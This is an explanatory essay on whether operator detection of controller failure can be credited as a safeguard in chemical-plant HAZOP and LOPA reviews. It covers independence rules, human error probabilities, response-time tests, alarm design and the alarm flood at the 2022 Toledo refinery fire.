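# Operator detection of controller failure as a safeguard in process hazard reviews

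## Control loops, hazard reviews and safeguards

In hazard reviews of chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, companies often claim operator detection of controller failure as a safeguard. Automatic controllers run these plants by holding temperatures, flows and pressures where production needs them, but they sometimes fail. Reviewers have to record what would prevent such a failure from causing an accident, and a common entry is that the operator, who watches the plant from a control room, will notice and step in.

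The idea behind the entry dates back to at least the 1970s, when Lees, in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, described the operator as the component that lets a control system check and repair itself. Lees also complained that designers studied the hardware in detail but rarely analysed what they were asking of the operator.

### Loops, alarms and trips

A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and a valve or other actuator that together hold a process value at a target, called the setpoint. Suppose a reactor has a temperature setpoint of 80 °C and warms to 81 °C. The controller compares the two temperatures and opens the cooling valve slightly. As the temperature drops back, the controller moves the valve towards its old position. The loop makes these corrections all day without operator action.

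Most controllers follow a rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller adds three terms, which depend on the current error (the gap between the reading and the setpoint), the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that over 95% of process control loops use PID. An engineer sets the weight of each term, and anyone who knows the weights can calculate by hand what the valve should do.

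A large plant has many such loops, usually run by one computer system, the basic process control system (BPCS). The BPCS also drives the operators' screens and raises most of the alarms. *Basic Process Control System*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, covers any system that receives signals from the plant or its operators and makes the equipment run as intended. It excludes safety functions rated at any of the four standard grades of reliability, so by this definition a BPCS is not safety equipment.

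An alarm alerts the operator with a sound or a flashing symbol when a reading crosses a set threshold. The alarm does not move any valves, so the response is up to the operator.

A trip works without a person. When a sensor detects a dangerous condition, logic triggers a valve or switch that puts the plant into a safe state, for instance by shutting off the feed. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), ordinary control keeps the process within its normal operating range, while a trip acts when the process is leaving its safe range. Engineers normally build trips separately from the basic process control system (BPCS) because this reduces the number of faults that could disable control and protection together, according to The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group concerned with functional safety standards.

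Lees thought trips were the control system's main contribution to safety in those years, and based this argument on how operators perform in emergencies. Lees concluded that the chance of an operator acting effectively in an emergency is too low to rely on for safety, but high enough to be very useful. Hazard reviewers have had to account for both ever since.

### An example reactor

The example throughout is a plant with a stirred reactor of 10 cubic metres. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from a real site. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling valve controls how much of that heat the coolant removes. The plant makes two grades of product, and one set of alarms covers both.

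| | Hotter grade | Cooler grade | Low alarm | High alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 80 °C | 60 °C | 55 °C | 95 °C |
| Feed, cubic metres an hour | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 11 |

When the vessel is full, material stays in it for an average of one hour at the higher feed rate and five hours at the lower. The contents begin to decompose dangerously at about 120 °C.

A conventional controller runs two loops here, one holding the temperature and the other the feed at setpoints the operator enters. The temperature loop matters more for safety because a heat-releasing reaction speeds up as it warms and releases heat faster. Cooling also increases as the temperature gap between the contents and the coolant widens, but more slowly, so past a certain point the temperature will keep climbing even with the coolant valve wide open.

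A similar accident happened in Florida on 19 December 2007, when a batch reactor at T2 Laboratories, which made a fuel additive, reached about 182 °C and the operator could not get cooling water to flow into the jacket. Willey (2021) recounts that the temperature and pressure kept rising, the vent could not keep up with the hydrogen being produced, and a second reaction that nobody had known about accelerated in the solvent. The vessel burst, killing four people and injuring 28 (University of Michigan, *Safety Module 1*, 2021). The operator had noticed the problem and was trying to start the cooling, but had no working means of stopping the reaction.

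### One row of a hazard review

The usual way to look for such events in advance is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, class it as one structured technique within process hazard analysis, and Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, trace it to the chemical company ICI in 1963. A team of engineers and operating staff goes through the plant section by section, combining a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For example, "more" with "temperature" gives the deviation "high temperature". The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and what protects against it, and records the answers in a row of a worksheet.

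For the example reactor, one row might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | Temperature control loop fails and the cooling valve closes | Contents reach about 120 °C and decompose; the vessel may burst | Operator notices |

Haugen and Rausand list defective control, along with cooling water failure, among the causes of an overheated process. "Loop fails" can refer to several different events. The valve may stick, the controller may freeze with its last output, or the sensor may stick. If the sensor sticks at 78 °C, a working controller keeps closing the cooling valve to bring the reading up to 80 °C while the contents get hotter. The operator's screen shows the same false 78 °C, and an alarm on that reading does not sound.

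In its handbook on hazard analysis, the US Department of Energy (2004) tells teams to describe the consequence as if active protections such as relief valves and trips had failed. They then ask whether the safeguards listed in the last column are enough.

A safeguard is anything a review records as preventing an event, detecting it or limiting its harm. In this example, the safeguards column contains only two words. A real team would probably also list a relief valve or a trip, but the example omits them to focus on the entry at issue. That entry is vague because it could mean that an alarm at 95 °C calls the operator or that someone has to spot a drifting number on a screen.

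Real worksheets have entries at least as thin. One worked example in the Department of Energy's handbook concerns a supply line for hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas. High temperature could cause a release that injures or kills people, and the only protection listed is a temperature gauge on the water heating loop, which somebody has to walk up to and read. The team took no action because it considered the event unlikely. Wen (2024), in *A Model of Proactive Safety Based on Knowledge Graph*, gathered 47 HAZOP documents from the internet and library collections. In Wen's sample row for a loss of flow, the listed safeguards include the visibility of the valves from the control room and the sound of liquid flowing from the tanker.

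Other teams ask for more than operator detection alone. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), a study of a dam's spillway gates, has one row that lists a controller logic error as a possible cause of a gate opening too little. The safeguards in that row are a check on the gate's actual position and a high-level alarm independent of the control loop. A person still has to respond to the alarm, but the signal does not come from the failed controller.

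### What counts as a safeguard

Specialists disagree on how much belongs in the last column. Haugen and Rausand's list is broad, including automatic control that compensates for a deviation and putting detection by a human operator in the same class as detectors and alarms. Lay, Long and colleagues, who worked at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, are much stricter in *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (2012). They distinguish controls, which keep a process within its normal range, from safeguards, which act once the controls have failed. By that test, the BPCS and the instruments that operators use to deal with everyday variation are controls. Their example of a safeguard is a redundant instrument with a separate alarm. They also accept an operator's response to an emergency, provided the team has verified several things about the procedure and training behind it.

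HSE also takes the strict view, at least for the hardware. It treats failure of the control system as part of how an accident begins and gives the system no credit as protection. The strict reading seems right for the row above, because a loop cannot protect against its own failure, and an operator who has only the loop's sensor to go by is not much better able to do so.

A backup safeguard also doesn't help if it has stopped working without anyone noticing. Lay and colleagues describe a steam-heated mixing tank where the operator was supposed to watch the temperature and shut off the steam by hand, with an automatic cut-off as backup. Someone had pulled the cut-off's sensing bulb out of position, and nobody responsible for the tank knew. When the operator did not close the steam valve at the prescribed time, the cut-off also failed to stop the steam, and the vapour caught fire, killing one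 person.

Relying on operators can also hide gaps in a hazard analysis. At the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, where a vapour cloud caught fire in 2022, the company's hazard analyses had identified the danger of a vessel overflowing. According to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists, the refinery had no safeguard to stop liquid naphtha spilling from a tower into a vapour line. AIHA adds that the refinery counted on operators to respond to upsets, but had not considered what would happen if the vessel downstream filled with liquid. The site's present operator has since added engineered safeguards to the units concerned. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* notes that these do not rely solely on human intervention.

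The entry matters even more because companies use it in calculations. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives an estimated frequency for the event in a HAZOP row by multiplying the yearly frequency of the cause by the probability that each protection fails when needed. HSE does not accept claims that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than about once in ten years, and it assumes that an operator typically fails one time in ten. The example row therefore comes out at roughly one decomposition a century if the operator is credited as a safeguard, and one a decade otherwise.

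### A different controller

So far the operator of the example reactor has had the advantage of typing in the setpoints. If the screen shows 88 °C during a run of the hotter grade, the operator can easily tell that something is wrong.

Later in the example, a learned controller chooses both the temperature and the feed. A learned controller's rule for choosing actions is fitted to data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews one way of doing this. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and adjusts its rule to make the total penalty, for things such as wasted energy or distance from a target, as low as it can.

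Bloor and colleagues call this kind of arrangement setpoint scheduling. The ordinary loops stay in place and hold the setpoints they receive, while the learned layer above them picks those setpoints to suit prices, demand and the state of the plant. In its guidance, much of which predates the current methods, HSE describes the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

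Even a controller of a familiar type can hide a fault by compensating for it. Wen simulated a stirred reactor under model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to plan the controller's moves. At 200 seconds, a faulty sensor caused an upstream heater to overheat the feed. At 400 seconds, the reactor temperature was still within its normal range because the controller was making the coolant colder. The alarm came at 550 seconds, when the coolant was already as cold as it could get. The operator in the scenario then increased the cooling water flow, which did not help. This was only a simulation with a scripted operator, but the reactor temperature gave that operator no reason to act for nearly six minutes after the fault.

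When the learned controller is in charge, nobody has typed in the numbers on the screen. A reading of 70 °C may be an error, or it may be a sensible choice that the operator would not have made. The HAZOP row and the factor of ten in the calculation could both carry over to the new arrangement unchanged. What must be true for "operator notices" to count as protection?

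## What a review must show before it credits the operator

The evidence a review needs depends on how it uses the entry "operator notices." In a HAZOP worksheet, the entry records that a person might catch the failure, but in a LOPA it can cut the calculated accident frequency by a factor of ten. To justify that reduction, the operator's response has to qualify as an independent protection layer (IPL), meaning that it works regardless of what caused the event and whether the other safeguards work.

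Stauffer, in *When is an Independent Protection Layer (IPL) not a Safeguard?*, quotes a definition of a safeguard as a potential protection layer that nobody has yet evaluated for effectiveness and independence. Many safeguards fail that evaluation. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, gives an example from a HAZOP of storage spheres, where one cause of trouble is an operator failing to switch away from a sphere that is running low. The worksheet lists a level reading with a low-level alarm, but marks it "not IPL; part of the cause" because the operator was already supposed to be using that reading. It also lists a low-level alarm from the safety system's own transmitter, which leaves more than 60 minutes to switch. That alarm is marked a "possible IPL", and the team recommended writing the response down and having every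 operator practise it once a year.

Every alarm that a LOPA credits should already be in the hazard review. When the consultancy exida surveyed over 200 safety practitioners, only 12.4% said this was true of all their alarms. Stauffer suspects that the hazard reviews were not thorough, or that teams saved time by not writing down every safeguard. Some teams may also look for an alarm only when they need one for the calculation.

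### What US law requires

US law requires something closer to the informal entry. Under paragraph (e) of 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), a hazard analysis must address the engineering and administrative controls for each hazard, "such as appropriate application of detection methodologies to provide early warning of releases". The rule lists instruments with alarms and hydrocarbon sensors as acceptable examples. The analysis must also cover human factors, the consequences if the controls failed, and the range of possible effects on employees.

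Paragraph (e) is about early warning of releases, which can come well after a controller has failed. It does not require a failure probability, a response time or evidence that an operator would notice anything. Other paragraphs require written steps for correcting deviations from the operating limits, and refresher training at least every three years. The stricter tests come from industry guidance.

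### The tests for a protection layer

Much of that guidance comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Bridges and Clark (2011) list the requirements for any independent protection layer (IPL) in *LOPA and Human Reliability*. An IPL must be independent of the cause and of the other layers, and able to stop the event. Its equipment must be maintained, and any people it relies on must stay in practice. The site must also have evidence for the failure probability it claims, and must document and audit all of this.

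Before crediting a human response, reviewers must name the signal that prompts it, such as "high-temperature alarm at 95 °C". Bridges and Clark also accept worrying readings and laboratory results as triggers, but these tend to be slow. If an operator finds problems by walking round the plant every four hours, Bridges counts at least four hours for detection. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives no credit for casual observation. It accepts checks only where a formal procedure requires them and somebody verifies that they happen.

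The operator must also be physically able to do what the review assumes. Bridges and Clark warn that some hand-operated valves take several people more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench. At T2 Laboratories, the cooling did not work, so the response would have failed this test however good the alarm was.

The response also has to be in writing. Bridges recommends a trouble-shooting guide, a short procedure that covers the immediate action and how to decide whether the alarm is real, find and fix the cause, and work around the problem. It is called a guide because nobody can predict the state of the rest of the plant. Operators may have no time to read it when the alarm sounds, so Bridges wants them to practise until the response is second nature. A site that relies on drills as its evidence may need one drill per operator per alarm each year. Auditors typically check the arrangements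 after the first year and every five years after that. The hardware also needs upkeep. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, describes a 2012 American standard for identifying and maintaining the alarms and other instruments that a site classes as safeguards.

### Fitting the response into the time available

Process safety time is the time from the start of a deviation to the harmful event if no person or system intervenes. The maximum allowable response time is how long the operator has to notice the deviation, diagnose it and act. Bridges wants the allowable time to be at most half the process safety time, but more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. A review therefore cannot credit the operator if the process reaches the harmful event within 10 minutes, or within 20 if the response requires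 work in the field.

Bridges checks an operator's response by adding up the time for detection, decision and action. Bridges allows 5 minutes for the decision if the signal is unambiguous and the unit is simple, and 10 minutes if the unit is complex. Both figures assume that a trouble-shooting guide is available. The 10-minute figure draws on 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, which gave a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. Bridges and Clark point out that those control rooms always have several operators, unlike many chemical plants.

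Suppose the contents of the example reactor would take 30 minutes to heat from 95 °C, where the alarm sounds, to 120 °C, where they decompose. If the deviation starts at the alarm, the operator may use 15 of those minutes.

| Minutes needed | Stop the feed from the control room | Close a feed valve by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Decide what to do | 10 | 10 |
| Act | 2 | 12 |
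| Total | 13 | 23 |

Only the control-room response fits. Both responses would fail under other versions of the rule, since in 2011 Bridges and Clark gave 20 minutes as the normal minimum for the allowable time. They noted that some organisations accepted 10 or even 5 minutes for responses made entirely in the control room.

### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

A response that passes usually gets a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, or one failure in ten, as HSE assumes. Bridges and Clark derive this figure by assuming that every human factor is at its best. They expect a PFD of about 0.05 under those conditions, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. Bridges and Clark think few chemical sites, if any, have most of those factors at their best.

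According to Bridges and Clark, fatigue can multiply error rates by up to 20, a badly managed workload by up to 10, and poor displays and controls by 10 or more. However, error rates seem to level off at about 20%, even in accidents that combine several weaknesses. Bridges and Clark therefore keep the PFD of a human response between 0.01 and 0.2.

Basic LOPA gives no credit for a human response with a PFD above 0.1. A response with a best-case PFD of 0.05 therefore loses its credit if that PFD more than doubles, which tired operators or a confusing screen could easily cause.

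In Bridges's worked calculation, the operator only narrowly qualifies for credit. The calculation starts from a PFD of 0.0008, for a task that someone practises several times a day. Bridges multiplies this by 2 for slight fatigue and by 3 for having no standard rules for spoken communication, both of which Bridges treats as normal in the process industry. Multiplying by about 16 more, for practice only twice a year, gives 0.079, which rounds to 0.1 and passes. By the formula in the same paper, practising once a year would give about 0.13, and the site would lose the credit unless its operators also practised on very similar alarms.

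Bridges and Clark assume a 100% chance of failure if the response is not in the written procedure, if initial training did not emphasise it, or if operators do not practise it often enough. Some operators would surely improvise successfully, so the assumption makes more sense as a rule for refusing credit than as a prediction of what operators will do.

### Four ways to validate the figure

The figure of 0.1 is therefore a claim about a particular site, and somebody has to check it there, which often does not happen. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 LOPA studies that companies operating British fuel storage sites had submitted to HSE. Most of the studies took 0.1 for the operator's response from a table in the relevant standard and gave no justification. The reviewers had only the companies' documents, so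 some sites may have had evidence that they did not submit.

Bridges describes four methods of validation, in increasing order of robustness:

- Expert judgement, in which experienced people review the claim.
- Generic data, meaning published failure rates from comparable settings.
- Prediction, which calculates a PFD from factors such as fatigue and practice.
- Site-specific data, from drills or from responses to real alarms.

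Expert judgement is enough to support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, explicit instructions and some feedback that the action is working, and a critical response does not involve several people. Otherwise the site has to calculate the figure or run drills. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a calculation developed at Dow Chemical, which is meant to take 15 minutes. It can show whether a PFD of 0.1 is viable, but it does not cover a claim of 0.01.

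Bridges thinks drills are usually the better choice, since they take about as long as the calculation. Both of Bridges's papers report drill results from chemical plants in Texas, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and the time allowed, then timed the response. The 98 tests covered 12 responses, and nobody failed. Average times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, and the limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes.

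This is decent evidence that trained operators can carry out a known response. With no failures in 98 tests, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Bridges and Clark double error rates from drills to allow for the stress of a real event, which would raise that limit to about 6%, still under the 10% that the credit assumes. But these figures hold only if the 12 responses are similar enough to pool, as the plants believed they were. Some had only five tests each, and five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of over 40%.

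The drills also left out detection. Someone handed the operator a card with the alarm written on it, so the operator did not have to hear the alarm or pick it out from others. Bridges and Clark state that the tests did not measure the chance of missing an alarm, and staff at the plants suggested using simulators to include detection and diagnosis. The best data in either paper therefore cover only what happens after the operator has noticed, and they do not test a HAZOP entry that reads "operator notices."

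In an example from Bridges and Clark, testing every operator on every credited response would take roughly 1% of working time. The unit has 20 operators and 130 credited responses, which makes 2,600 combinations. At ten minutes per combination, each operator would spend about 22 hours a year on testing. If all the responses are similar, a random sample of 131 combinations would be enough. Eight failures in that sample, or four after allowing for stress, would invalidate the credit for all 130 responses.

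### An alarm that shares the fault

The alarm on the example reactor depends on the part that failed, so it could receive no credit even with a good guide, enough time and yearly drills. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* excludes from the alarm layer any failed component that helped start the event. A site therefore cannot count an alarm from a failed tank gauge, or an operator response that relies on closing a valve that has already failed to close.

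In the example reactor, if the temperature sensor sticks at 78 °C, the high-temperature alarm on that sensor can't work. If the cooling valve sticks instead, the alarm still works, but the operator needs some other way to slow the reaction, such as stopping the feed. The HAZOP entry "temperature control loop fails" covers both cases, so the reviewers have to split it before they can tell whether the operator counts as a safeguard.

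The guidance applies similar reasoning to people who check each other's work. A check has no benefit if the error came from a source of information that the checker also uses. For the same reason, a check by an operator who reads the stuck sensor has no benefit.

An alarm may also have its own sensor but run through the same basic process control system (BPCS) as the failed loop. The fuel storage guidance quotes IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, as requiring designers to show that failures shared between the BPCS and the protection layers are sufficiently unlikely for the reliability those layers need. The standard also limits the credit for an alarm that runs through the BPCS to a factor of ten at most. A related clause, quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, covers automatic safety systems. These must not share a device with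 the BPCS if one failure of that device could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

CCPS's LOPA guidance describes two approaches to the BPCS. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* says that approach A generally meets IEC 61511. In a simple, conservative LOPA, if a BPCS failure is one of the causes, reviewers cannot credit any other control or alarm function in that BPCS unless the functions are completely independent.

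Analysts can credit an alarm that shares logic with the failed control loop if they can show enough independence. The alarm needs its own sensor and its own valve or other final element, and normally its own input and output cards. The site must also control who can change the program, and the LOPA records should include a detailed analysis. Even then, the BPCS can count only once as a protection layer against its own failure. The guidance stresses sensors and valves because in operating experience they contribute most to BPCS failures. That reasoning applies to a stuck valve but not to a fault in the shared logic, and the guidance also tells analysts to consider software and design errors. Some companies avoid having to judge independence by crediting no more than one function from the same logic unit.

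Others count the same equipment twice. In one study that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, a company listed failure of its automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling and also claimed the gauge's own alarms as protection. The company gave those alarms a PFD of 0.3, which the reviewers thought reasonable for the operator's part alone if the operator had no other tasks at the time. But if the gauge has failed, its alarms have failed too, and the operator's reliability makes no difference. Many of the 15 studies did not show that their protection layers were independent.

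### Companies disagree about the credit

Despite this guidance, companies disagree on how much credit to give an operator's response to an alarm. The abstract of a 2013 conference talk, *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, reports that some allow no credit for alarms in a LOPA while others allow a risk reduction factor of up to 100. In the survey behind the talk, about 10% of respondents took no credit, 35% took a factor of less than ten, and 43% took exactly ten (Stauffer, *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)*).

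One reason to refuse credit is that nobody knows the operator's error rate well. Bridges and Clark say it is troublesome to estimate and measure, and that some companies give no credit for this reason. Another reason is that several things have to work. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that the instrument must be in good order, the alarm must not be disabled or suppressed, and one or sometimes two people must respond correctly. If the equipment and the operator each fail one time in twenty, the layer fails almost one time in ten. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017), in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*, think a poorly performing layer could easily approach a failure rate of 50%, at which point it is no longer an IPL.

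On the other side, Bridges argues that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognise a false alarm, whereas an automatic trip would shut the plant down unnecessarily. *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*, a conference abstract, warns that companies that refuse credit may spend money on more robust safety systems when an alarm and an operator would have been adequate. It gives equal weight to the opposite mistake, in which a site believes it has dealt with a scenario but is unprotected.

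A factor of 100 is much harder to defend than a factor of ten. HSE accepts that a PFD of 0.01 may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training. Any claim of a PFD below 0.1 makes the alarm and the operator together a safety-related system, which has to meet a formal reliability grade. Under the guidance HSE cites, such an alarm should normally be independent of the process control system and stay in view while it is active. The written response to it should be simple, obvious and always the same. Bridges and Clark would consider 0.01 only if the operator has more than 40 minutes and specialists have carried out a full human reliability analysis. Drills could not easily confirm such a claim either, because a site would need about 300 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and about 600 with the allowance for stress.

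A factor of ten therefore seems fair credit for a response that has passed every test above, and an untested response seems to deserve none. The bare entry "operator notices" counts as untested until the reviewers can name the signal and the response.

### A known problem with a rehearsed answer

All of this assumes that a known deviation will produce a signal the operator notices and that the operator has rehearsed the response. A team cannot write a trouble-shooting guide for a problem it has not thought of, or hand out a card for an alarm that does not exist. Bridges's table of decision times allows 5 or 10 minutes for an unambiguous signal, depending on the unit's complexity, but a fault that requires the operator to diagnose something novel "cannot be used for IPL in LOPA".

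With some work, the 95 °C alarm on the example reactor could meet these conditions, as long as it has its own sensor. But no alarm sounds if the learned controller wrongly lowers the temperature to 70 °C during a run of the hotter grade, so the operator first has to work out whether anything is wrong.

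## Detection by alarm

An alarm is the strongest form of "operator notices" because the operator does not have to go looking for the signal. Its timing depends on settings that engineers chose, often years earlier, and its usefulness also depends on what else the operator is dealing with when it sounds.

### From a reading to an acknowledged alarm

In the example reactor, the BPCS compares each new temperature reading with the high threshold of 95 °C. If the alarm sounded at every crossing, a noisy reading near 95 °C would set it off repeatedly. ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, offers two remedies, which the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). A deadband keeps the alarm active until the reading has moved a set distance back past the threshold. With a deadband of 2 °C, the alarm clears only when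 the reading drops below 93 °C. A delay requires the reading to stay past the threshold for, say, 30 seconds before the alarm sounds. This prevents brief spikes from setting off the alarm, but it also delays the alarm for a real fault by 30 seconds.

Each alarm also has a priority, which the system shows by colour or tone. HSE wants the priority to reflect how urgently the operator must respond. It also wants the alarm message to give the condition, the part of the plant affected, the action required and the time.

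The operator then acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button, which usually stops the sound and the flashing. This does not prove that the operator has understood the alarm. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* divides alarm handling into six stages: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Acknowledgement completes the second stage, but the plant is no safer until the operator corrects the problem in the fifth.

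Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a set period. This is useful when a known fault keeps repeating, but the alarm will not alert the operator if the situation changes during that period.

### Which alarm catches which failure

The 95 °C alarm is an absolute-limit alarm. It sounds at a fixed value, whatever temperature the controller is trying to hold. Four other common types compare the reading with something else or check a different part of the loop:

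- A deviation alarm compares the reading with the setpoint. It catches a loop that has stopped holding its target, for instance because the controller has frozen with its last output.
- A rate-of-change alarm responds to how fast the reading is moving. It catches a valve that suddenly opens or closes fully, or a sensor whose reading jumps.
- A discrepancy alarm compares the position the controller asked for with the valve's measured position. It catches a stuck valve, but only if the valve has a position sensor.
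- A bad-measurement alarm checks whether the signal is physically possible. Many sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a broken wire, which gives zero, does not look like a cold reactor.

Suppose the example reactor is making the hotter grade when a fault drives the cooling valve shut and it sticks, although the controller is still signalling for 40% open. The contents warm from 80 °C at half a degree a minute, reaching 95 °C after 30 minutes, then heat faster and reach 120 °C after another 30 minutes. The table gives the time from the fault to each alarm, for illustrative alarm settings. It also covers two ways the temperature sensor can fail, and assumes that the control system discards an impossible signal.

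| Alarm type | Setting | Valve sticks shut | Sensor wire breaks | Sensor sticks at 78 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | Above 95 °C | 30 minutes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Deviation | More than 5 °C from setpoint | 10 minutes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Rate of change | More than 2 °C in 5 minutes | 4 minutes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Discrepancy | More than 10% from command for 1 minute | 1 minute | No alarm | No alarm |
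| Bad measurement | Signal outside 4 to 20 milliamps | No alarm | Within seconds | No alarm |

For the stuck valve, the absolute-limit alarm leaves the operator 30 minutes before the contents decompose, and the deviation alarm leaves 50. Bridges recommends that the response take no more than half of the available time, which is 15 minutes with the absolute-limit alarm and 25 with the deviation alarm. Closing a feed valve by hand takes 23 minutes, so it fits within that limit only with the deviation alarm.

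The broken wire is easy to catch if the system flags it as a fault. Some systems treat a dead sensor as a very low reading instead. The low alarm at 55 °C then sounds and the controller closes the cooling valve, so the operator gets an alarm for a cold reactor while the contents heat up.

The last column is worrying because a sensor stuck at 78 °C sets off none of the alarms. Its reading is within 2 °C of the setpoint and isn't changing, its signal is valid, and the valve goes where the controller sends it. Engineers can add a check for readings that have stopped changing, because a live sensor's reading always fluctuates a little. Without that check, the alarm has to come from a second sensor.

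### How many alarms an operator can handle

An operator looks after many loops, each of which may have several alarms. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms probably arrive faster than the operator can respond. In practice, the industry treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The standard's 2016 edition recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. According to ISA, the leaders of its alarm committee also led the work on the international standard, IEC 62682, published in 2014, and the committee then used that text as the starting point for the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

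EEMUA Publication 191 also grades the alarm rate just after a major upset, when the load is heaviest. In the 2013 edition, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is "hard to cope with". Above 100, the operator is very likely to stop using the alarm system.

CSB points out that the 1% target leaves a large gap. One per cent of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a site could have a seven-hour alarm flood every month, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target. CSB has asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including the peak rate.

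Operators can be busy during normal operation too. In the late 1990s, Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm management in chemical and power plants for HSE, and published the results in *Alarming performance* (1998). They warned that operators can miss critical events when an alarm system performs badly, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, HSE's report on the survey found that the problems behind the 1994 alarm flood at the Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable.

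The average operator received two to four alarms every ten minutes. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) takes this figure from the survey report and EEMUA's guide. The rate is well short of a flood, but it is still 12 to 24 alarms an hour. BP, which then ran the Toledo refinery, rated a month with about five alarms an hour as on target and a month with 31 an hour as "challenging".

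Many of these alarms require no action. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms led to any action. Operators who have learned that 13 alarms in 14 need no action may reasonably be slow to react to the next one.

Operators may not agree on which alarms matter. Bransby and Jenkinson's report included a questionnaire in which operators classify each alarm as calling for an action, calling for a check, worth noting, of little use or a nuisance. Atkinson tested it on qualified operators with at least three years' experience, who faced scripted faults in a realistic simulator at the industry's average alarm rate. Thirteen of them rated the same 28 alarms. All 13 said that one alarm required action. For another alarm, two said it required action, three said it needed a check, three thought it worth noting and five found it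 of little use.

Atkinson measured agreement among operators on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two scenarios scored 0.18 and 0.20, far below the 0.67 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. Atkinson attributes the low scores to the questionnaire, and its vague categories probably explain some of the disagreement. But these operators all had similar training, and crediting an alarm in a LOPA means assuming that every operator on every shift will interpret it as requiring the same action.

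An upset also adds other kinds of work. At the Scanraff refinery in Sweden, operators averaged 3.1 actions an hour through the control system in a normal week and 52.8 an hour during upsets, according to *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (1999). Operators also handled radio and telephone calls.

### The flood at the Toledo refinery

On 20 September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery faced an alarm flood for almost 12 hours, apart from two ten-minute periods when the alarm rate fell below the flood threshold. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. at a console that normally had one operator. During the last two hours, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per ten minutes. The day before, the console had averaged fewer than ten alarms an hour.

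The refinery relied on an operator responding to a high-level alarm to stop liquid overfilling a drum in the fuel gas system. The alarm worked, sounding at 6:10 p.m. with a high priority and the matching colour, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm had sounded at a higher level. The console received 55 alarms in between. One operator told CSB that at that point it felt like "alarms are still just pouring in", with almost everything in manual control.

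Workers outside began draining the drum, a task for which the refinery had no approved procedure, and released some of the naphtha to the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and killed two of the workers.

The alarms had also contained a clue to the source of the liquid. The most frequent one in the last 75 minutes reported high flow into the drum from the overflowing gas plant, and at 6:30 p.m. it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding the gas plant stayed open until 7:04 p.m., after the fire had started. An operator had also shelved two high-level alarms on the tower the naphtha was passing through.

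Better settings would have prevented many of the alarms. Six alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 activations in those 75 minutes, and CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable. It thought the operators could then have stopped the flow in time, which is plausible but hard to prove. The refinery's present owner has since adopted EEMUA's figures for the period after an upset. It now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*.

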